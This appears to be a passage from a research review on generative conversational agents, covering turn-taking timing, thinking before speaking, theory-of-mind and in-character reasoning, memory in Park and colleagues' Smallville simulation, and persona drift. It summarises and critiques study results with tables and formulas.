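This is good evidence that the whole system beat that baseline, but the two differed both in when the agents spoke and in what they said. Several complaints about the baseline were about content, such as everyone answering the same question in the same format. Better content can also make an agent's timing seem better. The baseline was weak at timing too, since its predictions were poor whenever anyone could speak next.

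Liu and colleagues chose their settings by trial and error and didn't run an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time, so the contribution of each stage is unknown. The pool of old thoughts might be essential, or the agents might do as well with only new thoughts and a threshold. Other researchers could test this, because the framework is available on PyPI as the Python package *thoughtful agents*.

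The Werewolf study is the closest thing to an ablation so far. Tanaka and colleagues compared their system with a version that still classified whose turn it was but didn't generate or rate thoughts. When anyone could speak, this simpler agent did so with a probability of 0.3. Ten people each watched three games from each version, 60 games in all.

The full system had a higher average on all six measures, including 5.0 against 4.3 out of 7 for engagement, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four of the ten viewers preferred the simpler version, three preferred the full system, and three rated them equal. With so few viewers, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the results suggest that the 82% preference was partly due to the weakness of the original baseline, although Werewolf is also very different from a casual chat.

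Private thought also required more model calls, with five for each trigger in the full system compared with two in the simpler version. Viewers often complained that the full system's players failed to answer direct questions, probably because the replies arrived too late, but some praised them for giving concrete reasons. Like the original evaluation, this one can't separate the effect of better timing from that of better content.

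### Holding a thought for a better moment

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, isolated timing by fixing the content of each message in advance. Small groups of people held 35 real text chats, then wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. Group members marked the best moment for each message and the range of moments they would have accepted. Fifteen models then had to choose when to send the same messages.

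When the models could see the full transcript, they chose a moment that at least one participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time. This fell to 19.0% when they saw the chat one turn at a time and had to commit to a moment. In that condition, they placed the message before any participant would have accepted it 46.4% of the time, and too late only 1.0% of the time. People who hadn't taken part in the chats did slightly better under the same conditions, choosing an ideal moment 23.7% of the time and speaking too early 39.7% of the time.

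The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 93% of their justifications for speaking, the models argued only that the message was relevant to the current turn, and in 0.14% they explicitly considered waiting. These models were choosing when to deliver somebody else's message, but Inner Thoughts may well have a similar weakness. Its threshold tests whether a thought is good enough to voice now, and its formula doesn't estimate whether a later moment would be better. The agent with the morning run waited because its thought scored poorly at first, and it might have voiced a moderately relevant thought too soon.

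A model can also be trained to decide when to speak. In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to output a special symbol whenever it should stay silent. It stayed silent in 96.6% of the cases where it should have, up from 81.7% before training, but a model that never spoke would score 100%. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) also counted missed chances to speak and found that models trained on examples missed about half of them. Further training with rewards that weighed interruptions and missed chances differently reduced this to between 19% and 22%. Both studies used conversations written by language models, so the results may not carry over to real groups.

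A model trained this way decides faster than an agent with a pool of thoughts, but when it stays silent it produces only a symbol. The agent keeps the thoughts it didn't voice and can return to them later.

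## Does thinking first improve what the agent says?

A private thought can affect what an agent says as well as whether it speaks. The agent can generate a reply straight from the conversation, or it can write a thought first and generate the reply from both. If $H$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the thought and $u$ the utterance, the second method produces a given thought and utterance with probability

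$$P(u, m \mid H) = P(m \mid H) \cdot P(u \mid m, H)$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to have the thought, and the second is how likely it is to make the remark once the thought is in its prompt. (In earlier equations $m$ stood for memories.)

Suppose two friends are camping in the cold with one blanket, a model speaks for the first friend, and the best thing it can say is that they should take turns. Without thinking first, the model suggests this half the time. If it thinks first, it guesses what the other friend wants. When it correctly guesses that the friend would accept a compromise, it suggests taking turns 90% of the time. When it wrongly guesses that the friend wants the blanket alone, it does so 20% of the time. If 70% of its guesses are right, it suggests taking turns $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 69\%$ of the time. If only 30% are right, it does so 41% of the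 time, which is less often than if it hadn't thought first.

The thought can help by giving the model more computation before it replies, or by prompting a search for memories that the conversation alone would not have retrieved. The thought itself adds no new evidence about the friend, because the model generates it from $H$. The evidence below comes from agents that converse, negotiate or play characters, except for some results on task agents near the end.

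### Thinking about the other person

The blanket is one of the scenarios in Sotopia, a benchmark in which two agents with private goals talk to each other and a language model grades the conversation. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, used it to test thoughts about mental states. Before each utterance, the model wrote down the agent's own beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge, and its guesses about the partner's. (Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others think and feel.)

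The goal score runs from 0 to 10 and measures how far the agents got what they wanted. The relationship score runs from −5 to 5 and measures whether the talk preserved or improved their relationship. These are the results on the hard set, 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, when the researchers changed only the prompt:

| Model | Goal, direct | Goal, thought first | Relationship, direct | Relationship, thought first |
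|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 6.24 | 6.67 | 0.77 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.26 | 5.86 | 0.58 | 2.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.96 | 5.27 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.22 | 4.80 | −1.59 | −0.52 |

Every score rose, and relationship scores rose more than goal scores. On the full set of 90 scenarios, though, Qwen2.5-7B's goal score barely changed, from 7.26 to 7.30. That difference is within the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.13. Many of the 90 scenarios are cooperative, and both agents can get everything they want, so thinking first has little room to improve the result.

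The judge was GPT-5-mini. Three other models ranked the methods similarly, and people who checked GPT-5-mini's reasoning found it valid 93.3% of the time. These checks support its scores, though agreeing with a judge's reasons is easier than independently arriving at the same score. Both agents thought first in these tests, and the scores average the two, so an agent may have done better partly because its partner had become more considerate.

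In *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents inferred their partner's mental state, wrote several candidate replies and picked one that scored well for empathy, strategy and consistency. A model judge gave these agents a goal score of 7.92, compared with 6.54 for plain agents. The 22 human raters saw a smaller benefit. On a five-point scale, they scored the agents 3.88 for goals, compared with 3.76 for plain agents, and slightly preferred the plain agents for depth. Much of the improvement could come from choosing among several candidates, even without the mental-state step.

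### Training a model to have useful thoughts

Hwang and colleagues also trained models to produce better thoughts, using a method they call ToMAgent. It starts from the opening turns of a conversation in which neither agent has reached its goal yet. The model writes two hypotheses about the mental states involved and two possible utterances for each, giving four candidates. The conversation then continues from each candidate for up to four more turns, with another model as the partner, and a third model scores how well both agents met their goals. The researchers kept every candidate whose average score was at least 9 out of 10, or the best one if none reached 9.

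They then trained the model on two kinds of example taken from the winners. In one it sees $H$ and must produce the thought $m^*$, and in the other it sees $H$ and $m^*$ and must produce the utterance $u^*$. The training loss is

$$-\log P(m^* \mid H) - \log P(u^* \mid m^*, H) = -\log P(u^*, m^* \mid H)$$

so training raises the probability of the whole successful pair. A thought counts as good here if the simulated conversation went well, whether or not it described the partner correctly.

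Goal scores on the hard set rose to 6.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.88 for Qwen2.5-3B and 5.68 for Llama3.1-8B. Some of the gain came from imitating utterances from successful conversations, which the researchers tested by training on the utterances alone. For Qwen2.5-3B, this produced 1.35 of the 1.59 points gained on the full set, but only 0.27 of the 0.92 gained on the hard set. Thinking therefore contributed more on the hard set, where the agents' goals were difficult to reconcile.

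Training also seems to have kept conversations from stalling. When the researchers allowed more turns, the untrained model's goal score fell, probably because the model kept repeating the same argument. When the model was prompted to think, its score rose slightly and then declined after 15 turns, while the trained agent kept improving up to 20. The trained agents wrote more about intentions and less about emotions than the prompted ones did.

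Prompting an agent to think first can make it negotiate worse. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted a four-billion-parameter model to infer what its counterpart wanted, choose a move and predict the response. They scored the model by the value of the deal it got, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion. Across four negotiation games, the prompt lowered the average score from 0.454 to 0.353. In a game about the terms of a job offer, the score fell by more than half.

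The researchers then trained the model on demonstrations by GPT-5.2. Imitating only the moves raised the average to 0.500, and imitating the reasoning as well raised it to 0.546. Adding the reasoning helped in all four games, though more than half of the extra gain came from one, haggling over second-hand goods.

Before training, the model identified its counterpart's preferences 62% of the time but predicted the next move only about 54% of the time. Training improved its predictions of the next move by roughly 30 percentage points. Versions of the model that predicted moves well also tended to negotiate well, whereas accuracy about preferences had little relationship to negotiating performance. This correlation comes from a modest number of trained models, but it makes sense, because knowing that a seller will walk away at $150 is more helpful in choosing an offer than knowing that the seller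 wants a high price.

### How accurate the guesses about a partner are

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's guess about its partner while holding everything else constant, which neither of the previous studies did. They used negotiations in which the right answer was known. Two agents bargained over five issues, such as the terms of an employment offer, and each had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth. Software could list every possible deal and identify the efficient ones, meaning that no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

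The 160 negotiations read well and were polite, and the agents reached agreement in 96.2% of them, in about six turns. But only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, and the average deal wasted 20.5% of the available value. In every scenario, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue and only had to notice this, yet they missed that outcome in 76.6% of deals. Picking at random from the deals both sides would accept would have missed it about as often.

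The researchers kept the transcripts fixed and asked a model 2,880 questions about them, changing one thing at a time. When asked for the other side's top priority, the model was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its stated confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong.

The main test used a reader that had taken no part in the negotiation but had its own points table. The researchers made that table either match the partner's priorities or reverse them, without changing the transcript. The reader correctly named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the reversed one, so it was evidently filling gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. With neither change it scored 53.8%, so this projection mostly showed up as lucky correct answers when reader and partner happened to agree. Rewriting the partner's messages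 in a different tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, while calling the partner senior or junior did not change it.

Li and colleagues also asked the agent what its partner believed about the agent's priorities. The answers matched what the partner had reported 72.5% of the time, even though the partner's belief was right only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they infer their partner's mental state. But a single model answered all 2,880 questions, so it was predicting its own reading of the same transcript, which probably explains some of the agreement. The projection result doesn't have this weakness, although it also needs to be repeated with a second model.

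In Sotopia, an inaccurate thought may still improve a conversation. An agent that writes "she is cold and worried about the night" is more likely to say something kind, which helps the relationship score even if she is mainly annoyed. A wrong estimate of the lowest price a seller will take has no such benefit. In *Mind or Message?*, agents in the half of the negotiations with better guesses captured the shared issue more often (26.7% of the time against 18.8%), but they wasted nearly as much value overall.

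### Reasoning that breaks character

A generative agent must also sound like a particular character, and step-by-step reasoning often makes it worse at this. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) compared direct replies with reasoned ones for 17 models on six benchmarks. Reasoning hurt more often than it helped on four of them: picking a character's motive from a list, replying as characters from *Harry Potter*, replying as characters from a Chinese collection, and a mixed test of social understanding and memory. It helped more often on the other two, personality questionnaires and questions answered in role.

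In one example, someone tells Jack Sparrow that his boat has been stolen. GPT-4-Turbo, replying directly, wrote "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced." After reasoning, it wrote that the ship had gone on a little adventure without him and that he would steal her back. The first reply is funnier, though the second still sounds like Sparrow.

The researchers propose two causes for the worse results with reasoning. The first is that the model has to solve a problem and play a part at the same time, so it plays the part less well. The second is that reasoning tends to be orderly and formal, and the reply takes on the same tone. They drew both from reading cases in which one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had done worse with reasoning, and they didn't test either cause by removing it. A formal tone can't explain the losses on the motive test, where the model only chooses an option. Two of the other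 tests partly measure how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, so they penalise a good reply that uses different words.

Models trained specifically to reason, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also generally did poorly. These models date from around the start of 2025, and later ones may switch more easily between reasoning and speaking in a character's voice.

### Reasoning in the character's own voice

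If formal reasoning is the problem, an agent could reason as the character would. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, trained a model to do this with a method called Role-Aware Reasoning. They first prompted a strong reasoning model to think with the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives in mind, and trained a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, on the resulting thoughts and replies. They then used pairs of examples to train the smaller model to favour the style of thought that suited the scene, such as factual reasoning for a scene of analysis or a more personal monologue for a dramatic one.

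| Version of Llama-3-8B | CharacterBench | SocialBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on replies only | 3.19 | 57.2 |
| Trained on ordinary reasoning and replies | 3.57 | 61.1 |
| The same, but answering without reasoning | 3.49 | 59.2 |
| The same, forced to reason for longer | 3.05 | 61.5 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning | 3.69 | 65.4 |

CharacterBench grades how well a model keeps up a character, and SocialBench consists mainly of multiple-choice questions about social situations. Role-Aware Reasoning had the best average on both. The model in the third row had learned from reasoning examples but skipped the reasoning when it answered, and it kept 0.30 of the 0.38 points that those examples had added on CharacterBench. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a stronger model's output, and thinking before a reply added only 0.08. The same model scored lower on empathy with reasoning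 (2.65) than without it (2.93).

Longer reasoning made the model even worse at staying in character. When the software replaced the model's stop signal with a word such as "wait" to keep it reasoning, the model's score for remembering facts about the character dropped from 3.81 to 2.59. Its SocialBench average hardly changed. Long deliberation seems to damage the skill of sounding like a character, but not the separate skill of knowing what the character would do.

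A rubric in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives another reason for in-character thought. Under this rubric, reasoning scores lower if it reaches the objectively best conclusion when the character, given their beliefs and mood, would have reached a different one. For example, an agent playing a jealous husband is out of character if it reasons its way to a calm and fair view of the evidence, even if it then phrases its reply well.

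*Guess What I am Thinking* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can work out what a character is thinking. Its test, ROLETHINK, uses the novels of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, which tell each chapter from one character's point of view. In 405 passages, the researchers hid the character's thoughts and had models fill them in. In one, Ned Stark wonders what he would do if another child threatened the lives of his own children. A second set of 211 passages has no thoughts in the original, so the researchers built reference thoughts from analyses by fans and literary experts.

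When the best models were given only a short introduction to the character, human graders scored them 2.5 out of 5 on the original thoughts and 3.7 on the reconstructed ones. The researchers' own method, MIRROR, raised these scores to 3.2 and 4.4. In MIRROR, the model lists past events that the scene might call to mind, searches the character's history for each one, predicts how others would react, and condenses everything into a thought. For example, when Jon Snow considers deserting the Night's Watch to join his brother's rebellion, the model predicts that his brother would be encouraged, his commander would be disappointed, and the Watch would hunt him down.

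The higher scores on the second set may overstate the models' ability, because GPT-4o had summarized the analyses behind those references and may have made them more like text a model would write. Three literary experts found the generated thoughts more logical than the references but emotionally simpler. Models could write anger and fear but had trouble with conflicted loyalty and suppressed guilt.

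Xu and colleagues then tested whether such thoughts improve role-play using, among other tests, the same motive test on which reasoning had mostly hurt. The thoughts helped all five models on this test. GPT-4o's score rose from 57.8% to 60.9% with simple thoughts written as the character, and to 67.1% with MIRROR. The two studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that Xu and colleagues prompted for the character's own thoughts, while the other study prompted for general reasoning.

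Memory accounts for most of MIRROR's benefit. On a test of characters' major decisions in novels, Claude 3.5 scored 58.1% with no thoughts, 61.2% with simple ones and 64.4% with MIRROR. When the researchers removed only the memory search, the score fell to 55.3%. Elaborate reasoning is apparently worse than a quick answer when the character's past is missing from the prompt.

### Matching the thought to the conversation

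More recent models have reasoning built in, and designers can switch it on or off. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, did this for two of them in four kinds of conversation, always with a simulated partner. Each cell gives the score without reasoning and then with it:

| Conversation | Measure | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
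|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia, hard set | Goal score, 0 to 10 | 7.92, 8.19 | 8.02, 8.09 |
| Emotional support | Overall preference, 0 to 4 | 1.47, 1.69 | 1.50, 1.72 |
| Asking for a donation | Dollars given, out of 2 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.67 |
| Buying at a good price | Buyer's margin | 0.40, 0.51 | 0.16, 0.38 |

A margin of 0 means that the price was halfway between the two sides' targets, and 1 means that the buyer paid its target price. Reasoning helped most for the buyer, who has to work out numbers and choose its next offer. It also clearly improved emotional support. The gains were small in the other two conversations, and for DeepSeek they were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

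General reasoning also didn't reliably help agents build better relationships. The relationship score in Sotopia rose for Qwen and fell for DeepSeek, whereas prompting for mental states had raised it for all four of the older models. If the aim is to get along with someone, thinking about that person's feelings probably helps more than lengthy problem-solving. In bargaining, the useful thought is a prediction of the other side's next move, and a small model may need training before its predictions are good enough to use.

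When a character makes an important decision, its thinking should start from recalled memories. For a joke, a greeting or a line that matters only for its voice, the evidence favours a short thought in character, or none. John Lin needed to remember that his son Eddy was writing a composition before he could ask about it. Thinking through a paragraph on Eddy's beliefs, desires and intentions first would have added little to the question, and might have made John sound more like a counsellor than a father.

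### Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

When an agent thinks before every turn, its designer has to choose whether to include earlier thoughts in later prompts. If the reasoning is built into the model, the provider may already have made that choice. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's servers remove reasoning from old turns and DeepSeek advises discarding it, while OpenAI recommends keeping it and Google warns of worse results without it.

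The same researchers tested eight models on tasks of two to eight turns using software tools, either keeping or deleting the reasoning from earlier turns. The actions and their results stayed in the prompt in both cases. The effect of deletion ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points for one model to a loss of 51.3 points for another. Model size didn't explain this, since models with 32 billion parameters covered almost the whole range. Other results on tool tasks fall well inside it. For example, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a benefit of about 2% to 5% from keeping reasoning.

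Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can increase or decrease how much new reasoning it does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which also studied agents that do tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was deleted and about 3,600 when it was kept. After deletion, it was presumably working out the same things again. But when the researchers used a plain-text format instead of the usual chat format, deletion nearly stopped the reasoning. A model that saw only its past commands wrote fewer than 20 characters of thought in 82% of its turns, compared with 16% when its old thoughts remained. The model seems to have continued the pattern in its context, which showed commands without any reasoning. In the chat format, where it always reasoned, generating a thought mattered much more than keeping it.

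Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning during conversations by changing how the agent speaks. The model makes each remark by calling a software tool, as it would to run a search, and receives the partner's reply as the tool's result. This makes the whole conversation one long task, so all the reasoning stays available to the model. Qwen's goal score on the hard Sotopia scenarios rose from 8.19 with ordinary reasoning to 8.66, and its margin as a buyer rose from 0.51 to 0.73. DeepSeek improved on all four measures too, though only slightly when asking for donations. Both models also wrote 42% to 82% less new reasoning per decision.

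Keeping the thoughts can't fully explain the improvement, because Qwen did better on all four measures with the tool format than in an ordinary conversation that also kept its reasoning. The format may draw on habits from training on long tasks, in which a model pursues a goal through many steps and adjusts to each result. The agents also became more businesslike. In Sotopia, Qwen ended 78% of its conversations itself, up from 52%. That suits an agent playing a buyer, but an agent playing a neighbour may not be very believable if it leaves as soon as the purpose of a chat is settled.

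An agent can also keep its conclusions and drop the reasoning that led to them. *EmoTrace* (2026), a system for emotional support, carries forward explicit commitments from each turn, so that later replies don't depend only on the wording of earlier ones. By the eighth turn, its choice of strategy was 7.3 points more accurate than that of a model trained on ordinary reasoning traces. It also recovered from a mistaken strategy in 1.8 turns on average, compared with 2.9 for the other model. Quick recovery matters because a stored conclusion about someone's feelings is a guess that informs every later reply until the agent revises it.

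## Does memory make whole agents more believable and consistent?

An agent can think well before a single remark and still portray a character poorly over several days. Three standards apply to whole agents: believability, self-consistency (coherence with its own past and character) and likeness (how closely it matches a particular real person). An agent that always votes the same way is self-consistent, but it lacks likeness if it represents a woman who votes the other way.

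Except for one study of coding sessions, the evidence below comes from agents that converse or stand in for people.

### Interviews with the characters of Smallville

Park and colleagues tested believability by interviewing the characters at the end of their two simulated days. They wrote five questions of each of five types:

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Introduce yourself |
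| Memory | Who is running for mayor? |
| Plans | What will you be doing at ten tomorrow morning? |
| Reactions | Your breakfast is burning. What do you do? |
| Reflections | Which recent acquaintance would you spend time with, and why? |

Four versions of each agent answered the questions, differing only in which memories the software could retrieve. A crowdworker, someone paid for small online jobs, wrote a fifth set of answers in the character's voice. The researchers recruited 100 judges online. Each judge watched a replay of one character's life and had access to its whole memory stream. The judge then ranked the five answers to one question of each type from most to least believable.

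The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which Xbox Live uses to rank players of online games. Two versions with equal ratings should each win about half of the comparisons between them.

| Version | Memories available | Rating | Chance that the full agent beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 | – |
| No reflection | Observations and plans | 26.88 | 69% |
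| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | The replay and the memory stream | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memory | Nothing from the stream | 21.21 | 93% |

The percentages assume TrueSkill's default settings. They come from the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a rating, $\sigma$ is the system's uncertainty about that rating, and $\beta$ allows for luck in a single comparison (25/6 by default). $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The full agent leads the version without memory by 8.68 points. Dividing by 5.98 gives 1.45, which corresponds to 93%.

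Memory therefore made a large difference to believability. Reflection made a smaller one, since judges would still prefer the version without it in about three comparisons out of ten. It did improve some answers. For example, when the researchers asked Maria Lopez what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday, she said without reflections that she didn't know what he liked, although the two had talked many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for composing music mathematically.

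The paper also reports an effect size of $d = 8.16$ between the full agent and the version without memory, and describes it as eight standard deviations. Usually, $d$ compares a difference with the spread of individual scores. Here, the standard deviations are TrueSkill's $\sigma$, about 0.7 for each version, which measures uncertainty about the rating, not how much the judges disagreed. With many more judges, $\sigma$ would shrink and $d$ would grow, even if opinions stayed the same. (The usual formula gives about 12 from the printed figures, so it's unclear how the researchers arrived at 8.16.) The 93% is a better guide to the size of the effect.

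### What the interviews can't show

All four versions answered from the same life history. The researchers ran the town once, with the full agents, and then hid some of the memories from the reduced versions. Separate runs would have produced different events and made the answers hard to compare.

Park and colleagues argue that this probably understates the benefit of the full design, because an agent without plans or reflections would not have lived through the same two days. Klaus's three lunches support that argument. But the judges also checked every answer against the full agent's life, which may have counted against a reduced version that would have acted differently over those two days. A shared history also hides any harm that builds up over time. If a mistaken reflection led an agent to make a series of bad decisions, the version without reflection would also inherit the record of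 those decisions.

The experiment therefore shows that access to these memories improves an agent's answers. It doesn't show how believably an agent would live without them.

The order in which the researchers removed the parts also matters. Observations added 4.43 points to the rating, plans another 1.24 and reflections another 3.01. But no version had reflections without plans, so plans might be worth more or less than 1.24 points to an agent that also reflects. The ratings also combine all five types of question, including questions an agent can answer without memories, such as what to do about a burning breakfast.

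Park and colleagues used crowdworkers to test whether the agents reached a basic level of competence, not whether they matched experts. A novelist who had studied Klaus for a week might well have beaten the full agent. The researchers hired one worker for each character and checked the basic quality of the answers to only one question, about a typical weekday. Four sets of answers failed, and other workers rewrote them. The workers could read the whole memory stream, yet the judges' rankings showed no significant difference between them and a model with no access to it. The workers may have put in little effort, or the judges may have rewarded fluent, detailed writing as well as knowledge of the character.

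### Two days in the town

The researchers also measured what the 25 agents did together. At the start, only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. Two days later, 8 agents knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party. The researchers traced both pieces of news to conversations in the agents' memory streams.

The agents also got to know each other. Of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 agents, the share who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. The average agent knew four others at the start and about 18 at the end. The agents invented hardly any of these acquaintances. Meeting about 14 people in two days is a lot, even in a small town, and may be another sign of how friendly these agents were.

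Isabella spent the day before the party inviting guests, gathering materials and finding people to help her decorate the café, but only five of the twelve invited agents came. Rajiv, for one, was busy preparing a show of his paintings. Four others who stayed away said in interviews that they were interested.

Those four answers would probably do well in the main experiment's believability interviews, which tested only what agents said. The mismatch appears only when someone compares the answers with where the agents went.

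This was a single run, with no comparison run using agents that had some components removed. Some memory was clearly necessary, because news can't spread among agents that forget every conversation. But the run doesn't show whether reflection or planning helped.

### How Isabella came to like literature

Some behaviour in Park and colleagues' simulated town became less believable as the agents learned about more places, because the model had more ways to choose an odd one. Many agents chose the café for lunch at first. After some of them learned about a nearby bar, they had lunch there instead, although the designers had meant it as a place to meet in the evening.

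Isabella's personality also changed. Other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event for her party. Neither suited her interests, but she rarely said no. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

Park and colleagues attribute this agreeableness, like Mei's formality with her husband, to instruction tuning. Memory probably made it last. Isabella agreed to the Shakespeare reading, and the memory stream let the software retrieve those conversations whenever it needed a description of her interests. Without the stream, she would have had no record of agreeing.

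Her answer is consistent with her recent conversations but not with the character the researchers wrote. People also pick up interests from friends, but they turn down suggestions they dislike. If every character is this agreeable, the town's residents may gradually become more alike.

### Forty encounters with the same person

Two days is a short test. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had pairs of characters meet 40 times. Each meeting was a Sotopia-style scenario, and the agents had memories of their earlier meetings. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 played the characters, and GPT-4 scored each meeting from 0 to 10 for believability and for goals achieved.

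GPT-4 turned out to be a lenient judge of believability, especially late in the series, when the agents' prompts had become very long. The researchers therefore gave it a checklist of eight failures that they had seen themselves. These included repeating a sentence, imitating the other character, chatting on after both sides had reached their goals, and confusing the present meeting with an earlier one. Each failure cost five points:

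$$\mathrm{score} = \max(\mathrm{initial\ score} - 5 \times \mathrm{failures},\ 0)$$

Two failures reduce an otherwise perfect score to zero, so a modest rise in errors can look like a large drop in performance. A person who checked 800 of GPT-4's verdicts agreed with 84% of them. The checklist also blurs the line between two of the standards, since staying true to an assigned character is a matter of self-consistency.

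When the prompt contained the full text of every earlier meeting, all three models became less believable and achieved less as the meetings went on. GPT-4o declined the most. Agents began to confuse their own identities with their partners', and their present goals with old ones. People who took part in the same scenarios with a model as their partner kept high scores throughout.

The researchers then replaced each transcript with a 200- to 300-word summary of what had happened, which negotiating techniques had worked, and what the agent had learned about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had nearly perfect scores on both measures through all 40 meetings, and Llama 3.1 declined much less than before.

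Goel and Zhu point out that an agent could do almost perfectly on these scenarios by treating each one separately, so the results don't show that good memory keeps an agent consistent. The summaries may have helped mainly by keeping old conversations from interfering. The study didn't include a version without memory, which would have tested this.

The researchers wrote five harder scenarios to test whether the agents could use their memories. Some followed up on earlier events, and others required facts or techniques from previous meetings. The agents with summaries remained believable, but their goal scores dropped sharply as soon as these scenarios began, while the human scores stayed steady. The summaries may have omitted needed details, or the models may have failed to use them. Either way, an agent can stay in character through dozens of meetings without benefiting from them, and measuring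 believability alone would not reveal this.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may cope better with a full history, as GPT-5.4 did with very long puzzle prompts.

### Why characters fade

Persona drift occurs when a model's behaviour gradually moves away from its assigned role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of a conversation between two copies of LLaMA-2-70B. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they proposed that this happens because the role is usually a short instruction at the start of the prompt, and the model gives it less weight relative to the later text as the conversation grows. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) cites later work in which, as prompts got longer, characters drifted towards the same average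 personality.

The software gives a Smallville agent some protection by putting a description of the character into each new prompt. But it also rebuilds that description from memories, so the description can change, as Isabella's may have done.

The subject of a conversation can also affect how well a model stays in its role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used models' internal activity, instead of their words, to measure how far they drifted from their default role as a helpful assistant. One model played the user in 100 conversations on each kind of subject, with up to 15 turns in each conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant role when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. A generative agent has to hold a different role, but the result suggests that a few emotional conversations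 might affect a character more than a long afternoon of small talk.

Summarizing an agent's past doesn't reliably restore its original role. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions, one of which had 9,643 steps, so this result concerns agents that do tasks. Some models drifted from their original roles almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Drift often remained after the software summarized the earlier session. However, the models were continuing sessions that other models had produced, so they may have been copying a style they would not have developed themselves.

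Another approach stores a character's identity separately from its experiences. In Smallville, John Lin's ten starting phrases are in the same stream as his routine observations, such as seeing an empty refrigerator, and compete with them for a place in the prompt. *ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a separate graph of beliefs, values and traits, with entries such as "Alice is politically conservative". Before each action, the model picks which kinds of fact are relevant, and the software adds the matching entries to the prompt.

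The researchers compared the agents with a graph to Smallville-style agents in a simulated election day of seven hourly steps, built with Concordia. From the fourth step on, the agents with a graph recalled their identities better with all three models tested. This measure of self-consistency somewhat favored them, since the software kept supplying them with facts about themselves. The researchers also wrote the graphs by hand and kept them fixed, so the test doesn't show how an agent should update its identity after an important experience.

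### Letting agents rewrite themselves

Ng, Joshi and colleagues studied agents that can do this. In *MicroVerse* (2026), 25 characters, who range from deeply helpful to ruthless, compete for water on a grid. Each has a fixed original profile and a current profile, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Reflection starts when importance reaches a threshold, as in Smallville, but here the software shows the model both profiles and some important memories, and the model may revise the current profile.

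Characters changed sooner when the reflection threshold was lower. In runs of 40 steps, five characters revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80, and one at 150, with the first revision coming on average at step 18.6, 27 and 35 respectively. The exact numbers are unreliable, because each threshold had only one run and many characters died before they could reflect. But the direction makes sense, since more reflection gives an agent more chances to redefine itself. Making characters reflect more often to deepen them may therefore also make them less stable.

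In a separate set of nine longer runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One example was "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." All the characters ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Ng and colleagues note that the model's training or the request to compare two profiles could have produced this language. In one run, a character called Hale revised its identity five times without completing a trade. The study measures how agents describe themselves, so a new moral boundary doesn't show that a character behaves differently.

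### Characters that agree too much

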